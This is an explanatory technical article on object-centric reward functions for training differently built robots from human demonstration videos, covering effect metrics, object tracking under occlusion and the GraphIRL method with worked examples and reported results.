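# Object-centric and scene-change rewards for robots with different bodies

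## Rewarding changes in the scene rather than movements of the robot

An object-centric reward is a score for a learning robot that depends only on where the objects around it are, how they move and how they relate to one another. The robot's own body is not part of the calculation. A video of a person doing a chore shows what happens to the objects, so a score based on them can train a robot whose body looks nothing like a human one.

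The method of training is reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. At every step the robot observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, and training keeps adjusting the policy so that the rewards add up to as much as possible over time. In the notation of *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), the sum to maximise is

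R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

averaged over whatever chance does along the way. Here s is the state at a given step, meaning everything about the robot and its surroundings that bears on what happens next; a is the action; and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, which makes distant rewards count for less. R is the reward function, and it does not come with the robot. Somebody has to write it by hand or get it from somewhere, and a demonstration video (a recording of someone doing the task) is a cheap place to get it from.

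In a simple example, a mug stands on a table, 30 cm from a thin coaster, and the task is to get it onto the coaster. A person does this with one hand in front of a camera. Two robot arms must then learn the task, one ending in a two-finger gripper and the other in a plain stick. The hand wraps round the mug and lifts it. The gripper can pinch the rim. The stick cannot hold anything, but it can push the mug along the table until it slides onto the coaster. Roboticists call the physical form of whatever performs a task its embodiment, so this is one task with three embodiments.

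### The correspondence problem

Software can estimate the pose of a human hand in each frame of a video, but the hand's motions don't translate directly to a robot with a different body. In *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap with Sim-to-Real RL using One Human Demonstration*, Lum, Lee and colleagues (2025) fit a human hand model with 48 pose parameters to their video, while the robot hand in their experiments has 16 joints. A simple gripper can only change the gap between its jaws, and a stick has no joints at all.

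A common workaround, retargeting, puts the robot's fingertips where the human's fingertips were and solves for the joint angles that get them there. Lum and colleagues see two weaknesses in it. Estimates of the hand are noisy, partly because the object hides the fingers. Even with a perfect estimate, the solver may find no workable joint angles, or may find ones that suit the task badly, because the two hands are built differently. Both problems matter most when several fingers have to coordinate their forces on one object. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, a survey by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), also notes that a video of a person contains no robot commands and that images alone cannot fully determine the forces at the points of contact, such as how hard a hand squeezes a mug.

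Copying may still work for a robot with fingers. Wang and colleagues list converting human motion into robot motion as one of the four main ways of learning from such video. But most of the hand's movement has no counterpart in the gripper, and the stick cannot grasp at all.

The general difficulty is called the correspondence problem. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, define it roughly as follows: given the observed behaviour of a demonstrator, which passes through a series of subgoals, find actions for one's own, possibly dissimilar, body that lead through corresponding subgoals. The hard part is deciding what corresponds. If two arms have different numbers of joints, no simple one-to-one pairing of their movements exists, though other pairings can still work. Dolphins that imitate people, for example, wiggle their pectoral fins when a person waves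 bent forearms, and use the tail where the person uses the legs. Even between two humans, more than one pairing is possible. When a teacher standing opposite raises her left arm, the pupil can raise the left arm too, or the right one, as a mirror would.

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn make the choice explicit with an error measure. They cut the demonstration into k pieces, compare the imitator's states and actions with the model's at the end of each piece, and add up the differences. If the measure ignores states, the imitator only has to match the movements, which results in mimicry. If it ignores actions, the imitator only has to match the sequence of states, or just the end result when k = 1.

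This nearly solves the problem for the mug, but "state" in their scheme includes the body as well as the environment. A stick cannot reach a state in which five fingers surround a mug, even if how it gets there doesn't matter. The reward therefore has to leave out posture too and depend only on the mug's displacement, 30 cm towards the coaster, which all three bodies can produce.

### The reward written out

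Split the state into two parts, s = (b, w), where b describes the acting body (joint angles, finger positions, the tilt of the stick) and w describes the rest of the scene. Let φ be a function that discards b and keeps some or all of w. Its output is the scene description. An object-centric reward is then any reward of the form

r = R(φ(s)), where φ(b, w) = φ(b′, w) for every pair of bodies or postures b and b′.

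Because of the second half of the line, replacing the hand with the stick cannot change the reward if the objects stay where they are. The reward also doesn't depend on the robot's action, which the general definition of R above allows.

For the chore, let φ keep the positions of the mug and the coaster, and let R be minus the distance between them in centimetres, measured along the table. The reward is negative until the mug reaches the coaster and zero once it is there. Here is the reward before anyone has touched the mug and again when the mug has moved two thirds of the way to the coaster.

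| Moment | Body | What φ discards | Mug to coaster | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human hand | open, 12 cm from the mug | 30 cm | −30 |
| 1 | Gripper | jaws apart, 5 cm above the mug | 30 cm | −30 |
| 1 | Stick | tip on the table, 3 cm behind the mug | 30 cm | −30 |
| 2 | Human hand | fingers closed round the mug | 10 cm | −10 |
| 2 | Gripper | jaws shut on the rim | 10 cm | −10 |
| 2 | Stick | tip pressed against the mug's side | 10 cm | −10 |

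The qualification "along the table" matters. Suppose that at the second moment the hand is carrying the mug 10 cm above the table. The straight-line distance to the coaster is then √(10² + 10²), about 14.1 cm, while for the stick, which never lifts anything, it is still 10 cm. The rewards now differ, although the formula still includes nothing about fingers, because the two bodies moved the mug differently and the scene description includes height. How much the demonstrator's body affects the reward therefore depends on which facts about the objects φ retains.

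Robots that get the same reward for the same scene can still end up with different totals. If the gripper moves the mug from 30 cm to 10 and then to 0 in successive steps, its undiscounted total is −40. A slower stick that moves the mug through 30, 20, 10 and 0 gets −60. This difference is harmless, since each robot only has to do as well as its own body allows, but it makes the totals an unfair way to compare the skill of two different robots.

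The first three rows of the table point to a more serious problem. Before contact, the reward is −30 whether the gripper hovers just over the mug or points at the ceiling, so the reward doesn't guide the robot toward the mug, and the robot has to find the first useful touch by chance. Lum and colleagues, whose reward follows only the object, address this by also taking from the video the pose of the human hand shortly before the object starts to move. They convert it to a pose for the robot hand and use that as a starting position for practice, so the human body still influences training even though it isn't part of the reward.

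### Effect metrics

The idea of scoring objects instead of limbs is older than its present use with video. It comes from research on robot imitation at the University of Hertfordshire in the early 2000s, where it answered the question of what an imitator should imitate. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2002), in *Imitation With ALICE*, distinguish three candidates: the demonstrator's actions, its states, and its effects. They picture a robot house painter who could repeat a human painter's brushstrokes one by one, or could throw a bucket of paint at the wall, so long as the paint ends up covering it evenly. (Their suggested test of success also asks for clean windows and a clean carpet.)

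The experiments used chess pieces as bodies, since each piece has its own rules of movement. A queen moves about the board and another piece tries to reproduce her displacements, at each turn choosing the move that most reduces the remaining distance. When the queen goes three squares east, a king can match her in three single steps. A bishop goes north-east and then south-east, which leaves it one square short, and it can never reach the target because the square is the wrong colour. With this procedure, a knight gets close to the target but not onto it, because every jump from a square that shares an edge with the target takes it farther away. Yet a knight can reach the target by going two east and one north, the same again, then one west and two south, though the second jump temporarily increases the distance. A policy that maximises a sum of future rewards can learn such detours, which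 is one reason to use reinforcement learning to match the displacement rather than a rule that always picks the largest immediate improvement.

The group moved from chessboards to tabletops with a system called JABBERWOCKY. In *An Approach for Programming Robots by Demonstration*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues (2005) had a person rearrange three coloured blocks on a flat surface, with a motion sensor on each block and none on the person. They compared the demonstration with the imitation using effect metrics, which measure the difference between two changes in the objects and "do not consider the state or the actions of the agents". The negative of an effect metric is effectively an object-centric reward, although JABBERWOCKY planned its movements and did not learn them from rewards.

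*Action, State and Effect Metrics for Robot Imitation*, a September 2006 conference paper by Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, presents the alternatives together. Its state metric adds up the differences between the two agents' joint angles, Σ|Sⱼ − S′ⱼ|, with one term for each joint j. Its action metric does the same for the changes in those angles from one posture to the next. Both sums require the joints to come in pairs. When they do not, these two metrics, unlike effect metrics, need a matrix of weights that sets how much each joint of the imitator should depend on each joint of the demonstrator. The researchers filled in these matrices by hand, and in one example a person's left arm controls the tail of a robot dog.

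They do need a decision about which effect to match. Suppose that in the video the mug moves from the point (0, 0) to a coaster at (30, 0), in centimetres. On the robot's table the mug starts at (0, 20) and the coaster lies at (15, 20). The Hertfordshire metrics now disagree:

- *Relative displacement* asks for the same shift as in the demonstration. The mug should go 30 cm to the right, to (30, 20), which is 15 cm beyond the coaster.
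- *Absolute position* asks for the same final place. The mug should go to (30, 0), which is 25 cm from the coaster.
- *Relative position* asks for the same arrangement among the objects. The researchers define it for three objects, whose centres must form a triangle with the same angles as in the demonstration; for a mug and a coaster the natural reading is that the mug goes on the coaster, at (15, 20).

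Only the last is wanted here, but the others are useful elsewhere. To lay a table, Alissandrakis and colleagues would use absolute position for a salad bowl that belongs in the middle, relative position for the forks beside the plates, and relative displacement to repeat a whole place setting for the next guest. If the objects start where they did in the demonstration, all these metrics require the same movement, so a single video cannot show which one the demonstrator had in mind. The researchers chose the metric themselves in each experiment.

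*Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, by Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues, applied one demonstration to two very different imitators. The researchers first worked out how the objects should move, a result they call "embodiment-independent", and then translated it into commands for each imitator. One was an arm that picked up blocks. The other was a group of three small wheeled robots that stood in for the blocks and drove along the required paths. These robots could match the blocks' positions, but their steering kept them from matching the orientations while moving, so the researchers left rotation out for them. All the tests were simulated on a flat surface, with exact measurements of the blocks. They show that defining a task by how objects move makes sense across bodies, but they provide little evidence of how well a real robot would do with an ordinary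 video.

### Three forms of the reward, and two questions about it

Current work defines R and φ in three main ways. The first gives a higher reward the more closely the scene resembles the final frames of the demonstrations. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (Kumar, Zamora and colleagues, 2022) does this with object graphs. The second rewards matching an object's path over time, so the robot's mug should be where the demonstrator's mug was at the corresponding moment. Lum and colleagues use this reward. The third rewards satisfying relations, such as the mug being on the coaster, in the order they occurred in the video, without requiring exact positions. *Dex-One2Many* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach.

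Some of these systems do not fully meet the definition of φ above. *GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) removes the robot from the scene description altogether, but Lee and colleagues keep a hand in theirs. One of the relations they reward is "the hand grasps the object", so a stick could never earn that part of the score.

How far a reward of this kind can be trusted depends partly on what φ discards. Lee and colleagues point out that a system that preserves too much of the video merely replays the recorded motion, while one that preserves too little leaves the task underspecified. The mug reward above preserves too little, since a mug lying on its side on the coaster earns the full score. Adding the mug's orientation to the scene description would fix this. Adding detail may not be enough to require that the robot carry the mug by its handle, because that requirement concerns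 how the robot moves the mug, and some preferences about how a task is done provably cannot be expressed by any reward on the scene description.

The reward carries over unchanged to a new body, but the policy does not. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) briefly explains why. Suppose a network maps a picture of a human hand near a mug and a picture of a gripper near the same mug to the same object state. A single deterministic rule for turning that state into an action would give the hand and the gripper identical commands, and it would fail because they move so differently. The paper therefore gives each body its own set of weights for producing actions. With the mug, the gripper must still learn to pinch and the stick to push, each from its own trials.

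## Turning video into boxes, poses, point tracks and graphs

The mug example treated the positions of the mug and coaster as known. A video contains only pixels, so software has to estimate those positions first, and errors in the estimates cause errors in the reward.

Current systems turn video into four main kinds of scene description, which need different inputs. A depth camera records the colour of each visible surface and how far away it is. A mesh is a digital model of an object's surface, made of small triangles. A mask marks the pixels in a frame that belong to one object. A vision-language model is a chatbot-like model that accepts pictures or video along with text.

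| Scene description | What someone must supply | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D boxes with distances between centres | An ordinary camera and a detector that recognises the objects | Rough place and size in the image, spacing between objects | Depth, shape and much of the rotation |
| Object poses | A mesh and masks for each object, usually a depth camera | Position and orientation in space | The contents of a container, bending, moving parts |
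| Point tracks | The object's name or a mask in the first frame | Motion of the visible surface, even if it bends | Whatever goes out of sight; depth, unless a depth camera adds it |
| Relation graphs | A list of predicates and a vision-language model; meshes and poses to check the relations | Which relations hold, and in what order | Exact positions, angles and paths |

### One frame as boxes and as a pose

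Kumar and colleagues run an off-the-shelf detector on every frame to draw an upright rectangle round each object. They describe each object by the coordinates of two opposite corners of its rectangle and the distances from its centre to the centres of the other objects.

This example uses the moment when the mug is 10 cm from the coaster, and leaves out the hand for now. A camera stands 60 cm away, level with the table top, and 1 cm at that distance takes up 10 pixels. The mug is 8 cm wide and 9 cm tall, and its handle points away from the camera. The coaster is 10 cm wide and 1 cm thick. Its box runs from (270, 230) to (370, 240), in pixels from the top left of the image. The pose lists the position of the mug's centre in centimetres (towards the coaster, away from the camera, and up), then its rotation about each of those directions in degrees.

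| Mug | Box | Centre to centre | Pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | (180, 150) to (260, 240) | 107.7 pixels | (20, 0, 4.5; 0, 0, 0) |
| On its side, rim towards the coaster | (175, 160) to (265, 240) | 105.9 pixels | (20, 0, 4; 0, 90, 0) |
| Upside down | (180, 150) to (260, 240) | 107.7 pixels | (20, 0, 4.5; 0, 180, 0) |

Tipping the mug over moves each edge of its box by at most 10 pixels and changes the distance between the centres by less than 2. A slightly inaccurate detector could produce errors that large. Turning the mug upside down changes neither. In the pose, one angle jumps to 90 degrees when the mug is tipped over and to 180 when it is turned upside down. The mug is a hard case for boxes because it is about as wide as it is tall; a wine bottle's box would change a great deal if the bottle fell over.

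Boxes also capture depth poorly. If the mug stands 10 cm behind the coaster instead of on it, its box still lines up with the coaster and only shrinks from 80 pixels wide to about 69. An overhead camera would show this error, but in its view the box of a mug hovering above the coaster would still line up with the coaster.

Poses avoid these problems but require more preparation. Lum and colleagues scan the object with a phone app to get a mesh, film the demonstration with a depth camera, and use a segmentation program, SAM 2, to mask the object in every frame. They feed all of this to FoundationPose, which looks for the position and orientation at which the mesh best matches what the camera recorded. When tracking an object through a video, it adjusts its estimate from the previous frame.

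The objects in an old YouTube clip can't be scanned, so Zhu, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-based Manipulation from Single Human Video with Open-World Object Graphs*, estimate both the mesh and the depth from ordinary video. They also ran a competing system, RIGVid, on a simulated task of putting cheese on a plate. It succeeded in 1 of 15 trials with an estimated mesh and in 4 with the exact one. Replacing its pose estimation with their own, which searches over a range of depths instead of relying on one estimate, raised this to 8. Their full system succeeded in 13 without an exact mesh, so a rough mesh can be good enough if the rest of the software allows for its errors. A careful reconstruction can also do nearly as well as a scan. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *VICON*, built meshes from video of the objects, using a printed board to fix the scale. On standard test objects,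 these meshes differed from scans by about 1 mm on average and led to closely matching pose tracks.

The six numbers that describe a mug's pose are the same whether the mug is full or empty, so even with perfect pose estimates, a reward based on the mug's final pose doesn't depend on whether the robot spilled the coffee along the way.

### Points on the surface

Point tracks don't require a mesh. In *Bridging the Human to Robot Dexterity Gap through Object-Oriented Rewards* (Guzey, Dai and colleagues, 2024), a researcher types a phrase such as "orange card", and software finds and masks that object in the first frame. A program called CoTracker then follows a set of points inside the mask through the rest of the video and outputs a pair of image coordinates for each point in each frame.

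Guzey and colleagues mostly reduce these tracks to their average displacement since the first frame, which loses much of what the tracks contain. When the mug tips over on the spot, points near the rim and points near the base move in opposite directions, and the average shifts by only about 5 pixels. For one task, opening a music box, they therefore added a rotation term:

δ_rot = (1/N) Σ (pᵢᵗ − P̂ᵗ) × (pᵢ¹ − P̂¹)

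pᵢᵗ is the position of point i in frame t, P̂ᵗ is the average position of all N points in that frame, and × is the cross product. For a rigid object rotating in the image plane, the term is proportional to the sine of the rotation angle, so it is largest when a mug is on its side and returns to zero when the mug is upside down.

The approach suits objects that a rigid mesh represents poorly. Guzey and colleagues used it for a thin card, a sheet of paper and the music box, whose lid swings open. Their tracks are 2D, but when Zhu and colleagues have a depth camera, they use it to turn the same kind of track into a 3D path.

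### Relations written by a language model

A scene graph can contain a lot of geometry or almost none. *3D Scene Graphs* (Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues, 2026) defines it so that every node corresponds to a region of space and the edges represent relations such as "next to" or "contained in". Zhu and colleagues use a similar graph, in which object nodes hold clouds of 3D points and each edge records whether two things are touching.

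Lee and colleagues replace coordinates with relations. They give a vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the whole video and a fixed list of predicates, and ask which relations become true and in what order. A query takes 12 to 21 seconds and costs less than five cents. For the mug, the answer should be grasp(hand, mug) followed by on_top(mug, coaster). Software then adds the approach phases, such as the mug nearing the coaster. The prompt restricts the model to the listed predicates, so the graph cannot include a requirement that isn't on the list, such as the handle pointing left. They tried this on five clips of four to seven seconds each, which is little evidence about longer or messier videos.

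Each predicate also needs a test. For "on top", the relation holds if the distance from the bottom of the upper object to a disk on top of the lower one is within a tolerance. A mug passes at the centre of the coaster or near its edge, whichever way its handle points. The model also labels whether an object normally stands upright, but the system uses that label to set up practice scenes, not as a relation in the graph.

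These tests need object positions, so relation graphs still require pose estimation, but not on the demonstration video. Lee and colleagues reconstruct the objects from the first frame, before the hand blocks the view, or use existing design files. Only the language model processes the rest of the video. During training, the simulator supplies exact poses. On the real robot, the policy relies on two depth cameras and a variant of FoundationPose.

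### Choosing the objects

Somebody has to decide which objects to include in the description. In Lum and colleagues' system, this happens with the phone scan. The target object gets a mesh and a tracked pose, and the surroundings become a separate mesh. In Guzey and colleagues' system, it happens when the researcher types the phrase.

Zhu and colleagues give sample frames to a vision-language model, which lists the objects that matter to the task and marks which ones the person manipulates. Other programs then find these objects in the first frame and track their masks through the video.

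Lee and colleagues also use a model, but their prompt contains detailed rules. An object is relevant if the hand holds it, if another object ends up on or in it, if a tool acts on it, or if it holds something up at the start. The model must leave out the work surface and describe each object by its appearance, as in "white ceramic mug", because the segmentation program cannot use a vague word like "container". The researchers therefore still decide what kinds of objects are relevant, and the model applies their rules to a particular video. A laptop beside the coaster fits none of these rules, so the reward would not change if the robot knocked the laptop to the floor.

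### When the hand covers the object

Tracking is least reliable while a hand is on the object, which is also when the object usually moves. Jeon and colleagues measured this by comparing trackers with a precise marker-based motion-capture system while people picked up, carried and put down five rigid objects, including a mug, in front of one depth camera. FoundationPose was off by more than 2 cm or 15 degrees in 50.9% of 47,222 frames, and two other trackers did worse. Its median errors were 4.0 mm and 2.7 degrees when the object was reasonably visible, and 21.8 mm and 33.9 degrees when it was largely hidden. With the larger errors, a mug reward of −10 could come out between about −12 and −8, and an upright mug could appear more than a third of the way to lying down.

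The errors also continue after the occlusion ends. FoundationPose failed on 38.8% of the frames in which the object was fairly visible, nearly always because it had lost the object earlier and never recovered. The test was hard because nobody reset the trackers after a failure. Jeon and colleagues also set the boundary between "visible" and "occluded" according to where FoundationPose first failed, which probably increases the difference between the two conditions. Their own system failed on only 2.5% of frames, but it doesn't work on ordinary video because it needs a demonstrator in a sensor glove. When the glove detects a firm grip, the software treats the object as moving with the hand.

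*You Only Touch Once* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an even steeper decline in accuracy with four other objects. FoundationPose's average error rose from 5.5 mm and 5.4 degrees in a clear view to 82.9 mm and 85.6 degrees when a hand covered more than half of the object. In one example, it tracked the hand instead.

Point trackers also make errors when points go out of view. *MV-TAP* (2025) tested CoTracker3, a newer version of CoTracker, on DexYCB, a collection of videos of people grasping household objects. For points that frequently passed in and out of view, its position accuracy was 43.4%, averaged over several tolerances, and it correctly judged whether a point was visible 66.6% of the time. The method in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) picks a new grid of points whenever more than 30% of those on the relevant objects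 disappear. This lets tracking continue, but the new points have no history connecting them to the start of the video. Sometimes no visible points remain to pick, as in a task from *3PoinTr* (2026) where paper is thrown away and every point on it is out of sight by the last frame. An earlier method discarded any track with a gap, so it learned nothing about how the paper moved, whereas *3PoinTr* keeps the visible parts.

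The harm a tracking error does depends on where it enters. Lum and colleagues train in simulation, where the object's current pose is known exactly, so a tracking error in the video distorts only the path the robot should follow. Guzey and colleagues train on a real robot hand and track the object in every attempt, so new errors can enter the reward throughout training.

Lee and colleagues' policy is vulnerable to pose errors after training, when it needs live poses. They give more weight to the camera whose estimate agrees better with its depth image, and if both cameras lose the object, they extrapolate its motion for up to half a second. They also train the policy with deliberate pose errors of up to 3 cm along each axis and 5 degrees of rotation. That range covers the typical position error that Jeon and colleagues found under occlusion, but not the typical rotation error of 34 degrees.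 The policy therefore depends heavily on the second camera having a clear view.

### Symmetric, shiny and flexible objects

Some objects' rotation is hard to track even when they are in plain sight. A plain cylinder looks the same however far it turns about its axis, so a tracker can report a rotation that never happened. The same can happen with a mug if its handle is out of view. Lum and colleagues compare poses using a few reference points fixed to the object, and for symmetric objects they remove or move points so that meaningless rotations don't affect the reward. Lee and colleagues don't average two cameras' estimates if they differ by more than 20 degrees, since one of them may have flipped.

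Ye and colleagues list transparent, reflective and plain surfaces as further causes of failure. Lee and colleagues found that a depth camera can fail even on white paper, giving no reading over much of the sheet.

No single position and orientation can describe scissors or a towel, however accurate the tracker. Lee and colleagues' reconstruction handles only rigid objects. Someone would have to model a hinged object by hand, since one video may not show where the hinge is or how far it opens. Point tracks can follow such an object without a model of the hinge, as they did with the music box, if enough of its surface stays in view.

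## Learning task progress from human videos with object graphs

In the mug example, a person wrote the formula that turns the scene description into a reward. For many tasks, nobody has such a formula, or the obvious one trains the robot badly. Inverse reinforcement learning instead derives the reward from demonstrations by fitting a function that scores scenes higher the closer they are to what the demonstrators were trying to achieve.

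GraphIRL, by Kumar and colleagues, learns to estimate how far along a task is by watching a few hundred short clips of people doing it, using only boxes around the objects and the hand. The robot's reward rises as its own scene gets closer to the finished state. Two earlier systems already had most of GraphIRL's components.

### Two forerunners

Sieb, Xian and colleagues (2019), in *Graph-Structured Visual Imitation*, compared a robot's scene with a single human video, step by step. Their graph has a node with a 3D position for each object, for selected points on the objects, and for the demonstrator's hand. On the robot's side the gripper takes the hand's place. At each step the robot incurs a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed:

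C = Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ ‖(xᵢ − xⱼ) − (x′ᵢ − x′ⱼ)‖

The sum runs over pairs of nodes, where xᵢ and xⱼ are their positions in the video and x′ᵢ and x′ⱼ are the positions of the matching nodes in front of the robot. If the mug is 20 cm from the coaster in the video's tenth frame and 26 cm away in the same direction at the robot's tenth step, that pair adds 6 cm to the cost before weighting. The factor aᵢⱼ is 1 for pairs that include the object that is moving or about to move, and 0 for all other pairs. The researchers set the weights wᵢⱼ by hand.

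With one video per task, a Baxter robot learned to push a block to within 1 cm of its target in all five training runs. It succeeded in four of five runs with a smaller block that did not appear in the video. It also learned to stack and to pour. The hand node was important to these results. To push a block round a right-angled corner, the robot has to change where it touches the block, so the researchers raised the weight on the hand from 1 to 50 for this variant. The main restriction is that the cost function compares each robot step with the video frame of the same number, so a robot that works more slowly than the person is penalized for being late even if it does everything else right.

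*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) learns a general measure of progress from many videos instead of following a frame-by-frame schedule. In the paper's example, a person putting five pens into a cup would probably scoop up all five, while a two-finger gripper might have to carry them one at a time, so no single schedule suits both. A neural network converts each image into an embedding, here a list of 32 numbers. The reward is the scaled negative squared distance from the current embedding to the average embedding of the videos' last frames. In one experiment, the network learned from real videos of people pushing an object, and a simulated robot arm then learned the task faster than it did with only the simulator's own success signal. Zakka and colleagues did not train a policy on a physical robot.

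XIRL's embedding depends on pixels, and Kumar and colleagues found that it tracked progress much worse when the robot's surroundings looked different from those in the videos. GraphIRL keeps XIRL's training method and form of reward but replaces the image with a graph of boxes. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) presents this as a way to avoid learning from noisy visual input.

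### From boxes to an embedding

Suppose one frame of the mug video shows the mug, the coaster and a hand. Kumar and colleagues use a detector trained on YouTube footage to find hands and objects, so this frame gives three boxes. Each box becomes a node oᵢ, the list of corner coordinates and centre distances described earlier. Every node is connected to every other node.

An interaction network then combines these lists. It consists of three small neural networks, A, B and C, each with two layers. For object i it calculates

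hᵢ = C( A(oᵢ) + Σⱼ B(oᵢ, oⱼ) ), with j running over all the other objects.

A processes the mug's box on its own. B processes the mug's box together with the coaster's, and then together with the hand's, and the results are added up. C turns the total into the mug's final code. The same three networks produce the codes for the coaster and the hand. The embedding of the whole frame is the average of the codes,

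ψ = (1/m) Σᵢ hᵢ,

where m is the number of objects, in this case three. It has 128 numbers.

Textures and colours can't affect ψ because they aren't used to compute it. A red cube on a white table and a wooden block on a carpet produce the same embedding if their boxes match. The nodes don't contain a label for the kind of object either. If a task requires a particular one of two equally large blocks, the network has little information to tell them apart.

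### Temporal cycle-consistency

Before training, the 128 numbers have no useful meaning. Training should make them similar for frames from the same stage of the task and different for frames from different stages, but nobody has labeled the stages in the videos. *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning* (Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues, 2019) presents a training method that doesn't need these labels. It picks a frame in one video, finds the most similar frame in another video, and then finds the frame in the first video most similar to that one. If the embedding is good, this last frame is the one it started with.

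Here is an example with two videos of three frames each and an embedding of one number instead of 128. Two people move two different mugs onto two different coasters.

| | Frame 1: mug at the start | Frame 2: mug halfway | Frame 3: mug on the coaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Video B | 0 | 3.5 | 4 |

Frame 1 of video A has the value 0. The nearest value in video B is also 0, which leads back to frame 1 of A, so this frame is cycle-consistent. Frame 3 is as well. Frame 2 of A has the value 2, and the nearest value in B is 3.5, at a distance of 1.5. The value in A nearest to 3.5 is 4, which belongs to frame 3. Frame 2 is therefore not cycle-consistent, because the embedding has placed the halfway point of video B too close to the end.

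This test only gives a yes or no, and training a neural network requires a quantity that changes smoothly when the embedding changes slightly. The method therefore replaces "the nearest frame" with a weighted average in which nearer frames count for more. Let uₙ be the embedding of frame n in video A, and vₖ the embedding of frame k in video B. The outward trip leads to

ṽ = Σₖ αₖvₖ, where αₖ = exp(−‖uₙ − vₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖uₙ − vⱼ‖²).

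The return trip gives each frame of A a weight,

βₖ = exp(−‖ṽ − uₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖ṽ − uⱼ‖²).

The average frame number on return is μ = Σₖ βₖk, and the loss, which training tries to reduce, is (μ − n)².

For frame 2 of video A, the squared distances to the frames of B are 4, 2.25 and 4. These give weights of about 0.13, 0.74 and 0.13, so ṽ = 0.74 × 3.5 + 0.13 × 4, or about 3.11. When ṽ is compared with the three frames of A, they get weights of about 0.00, 0.39 and 0.61. The average frame number is 2.61, and the loss is 0.61², or about 0.37. If training lowers the middle value of B from 3.5 to 2, the weights become symmetrical, the average frame number is exactly 2 and the loss for this frame is zero.

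Kumar and colleagues also list a "temperature" of 0.1 among their settings. If applied in the usual way, this multiplies the squared distances by ten before the weighting, so the nearest frame gets nearly all the weight. The average frame number in the example would then be almost exactly 3 and the loss 1, which agrees with the yes-or-no test.

The network can't get a perfect score by giving every frame the same embedding, because all the weights would then be equal and every trip would return to frame 2 on average, which is wrong for frames 1 and 3. But some trips that fail can still get a perfect score. If the return weights for frame 2 were ½, 0 and ½, the average would still be 2, even though frame 2 had no weight. Dwibedi and colleagues therefore preferred a loss that also penalises a wide spread of weights. On videos of people pouring drinks, a classifier using the resulting embeddings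 identified the stage correctly in 91.8% of frames, compared with 86.2% for embeddings trained with the plain squared error. XIRL and GraphIRL both give the plain squared error as their formula.

Cycle-consistency favors any feature that changes in the same order in every video, whether or not it matters for the task. If all the demonstrators moved their hands steadily to the right, the hand's position alone would indicate the stage very well, and nothing in the training would favor the mug's position over it. Variety in the videos makes this less likely. The method also assumes that the stages come in roughly the same order. A person stirring a cup returns to the same scene repeatedly, so a round trip that starts in the first turn of the spoon could easily end in the third.

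### The reward

After training, Kumar and colleagues freeze the network and define the reward as

r = −(1/c) ‖ψ − g‖².

ψ is the embedding of the robot's current scene, g is the goal embedding, and c is a scaling factor equal to the average distance between the first and last embeddings of the training videos. In the notation of the first section, the detector does the job of φ, and everything from the interaction network to the squared distance makes up R.

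The paper gives g as the sum of the embeddings of all the final frames, but it should probably be their average. Zakka and colleagues, whose reward Kumar and colleagues adopt, divide by the number of videos. In the small example, once the values of both videos are 0, 2 and 4, the average of the two final values is 4, and a finished task gets the maximum reward of 0. The sum would be 8, and with 198 such videos it would be 792, far from any scene in the demonstrations.

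With g = 4 and c = 4, the reward is −4 at the start, −1 at the halfway point and 0 at the end. This gives the robot feedback throughout the task, whereas a success signal would stay the same until the mug reached the coaster. Because the distance is squared, the reward rises by 3 in the first half of the task but by only 1 in the second. A small error near the goal therefore lowers the reward very little.

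The demonstrations contain only successes, while a robot learning by trial and error spends much of its time in scenes that no demonstrator produced. Training doesn't directly determine the score of a mug on the floor, for example. Kumar and colleagues plotted the reward for one failed attempt at each of their three tasks, and the results were sensible. When the robot was supposed to put a peg in a box, the reward increased until the peg went into the table. But three examples can't rule out bad scores elsewhere, and reinforcement learning tends to find them because it searches for whatever earns the most reward.

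### Experiments with videos of people

Kumar and colleagues trained rewards for three tasks. In Reach, the robot moves the end of its arm to a coloured marker. In Push, it pushes a cube to a goal. In Peg in Box, it puts a peg that is already tied to the end of its arm into a box. They recorded 256 videos of people for Reach and 162 for Peg in Box, and took 198 for Push from an earlier project. The clips average 4.5 seconds for Reach and 4.7 for Peg in Box, or about 19 and 13 minutes of footage in total. The Reach videos include 18 kinds of marker. None of the three sets had to look like the robot's surroundings.

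The robot learned in simulation. Its policy received images from two cameras, and the researchers calculated the boxes used for the reward from the simulator's exact object positions. As in Lum and colleagues' system, errors could therefore enter only through the videos. The comparison methods used the same learning algorithm with either XIRL's reward or a hand-written one based on the squared distance to the goal.

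In simulated Push, the policy succeeded in 83.2% of attempts with GraphIRL's reward, 51.2% with the hand-written reward and 18.7% with XIRL's. In Reach, the success rate was 100% with both GraphIRL and the hand-written reward, and 47.7% with XIRL. In Peg in Box, GraphIRL and the hand-written reward again performed similarly, and the pixel-based methods failed. The success criteria were fairly generous, since the cube in Push only had to end up within 10 cm of the goal, and the limits for Reach and Peg in Box were 5 and 8 cm.

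Kumar and colleagues then ran the policies on a physical xArm robot, 15 times per task and method. They report success rates, which correspond to these numbers of successful trials:

| Task | GraphIRL | Hand-written reward | XIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Reach | 13 | 14 | 4 |
| Peg in Box | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| All 45 trials | 30 | 30 | 9 |

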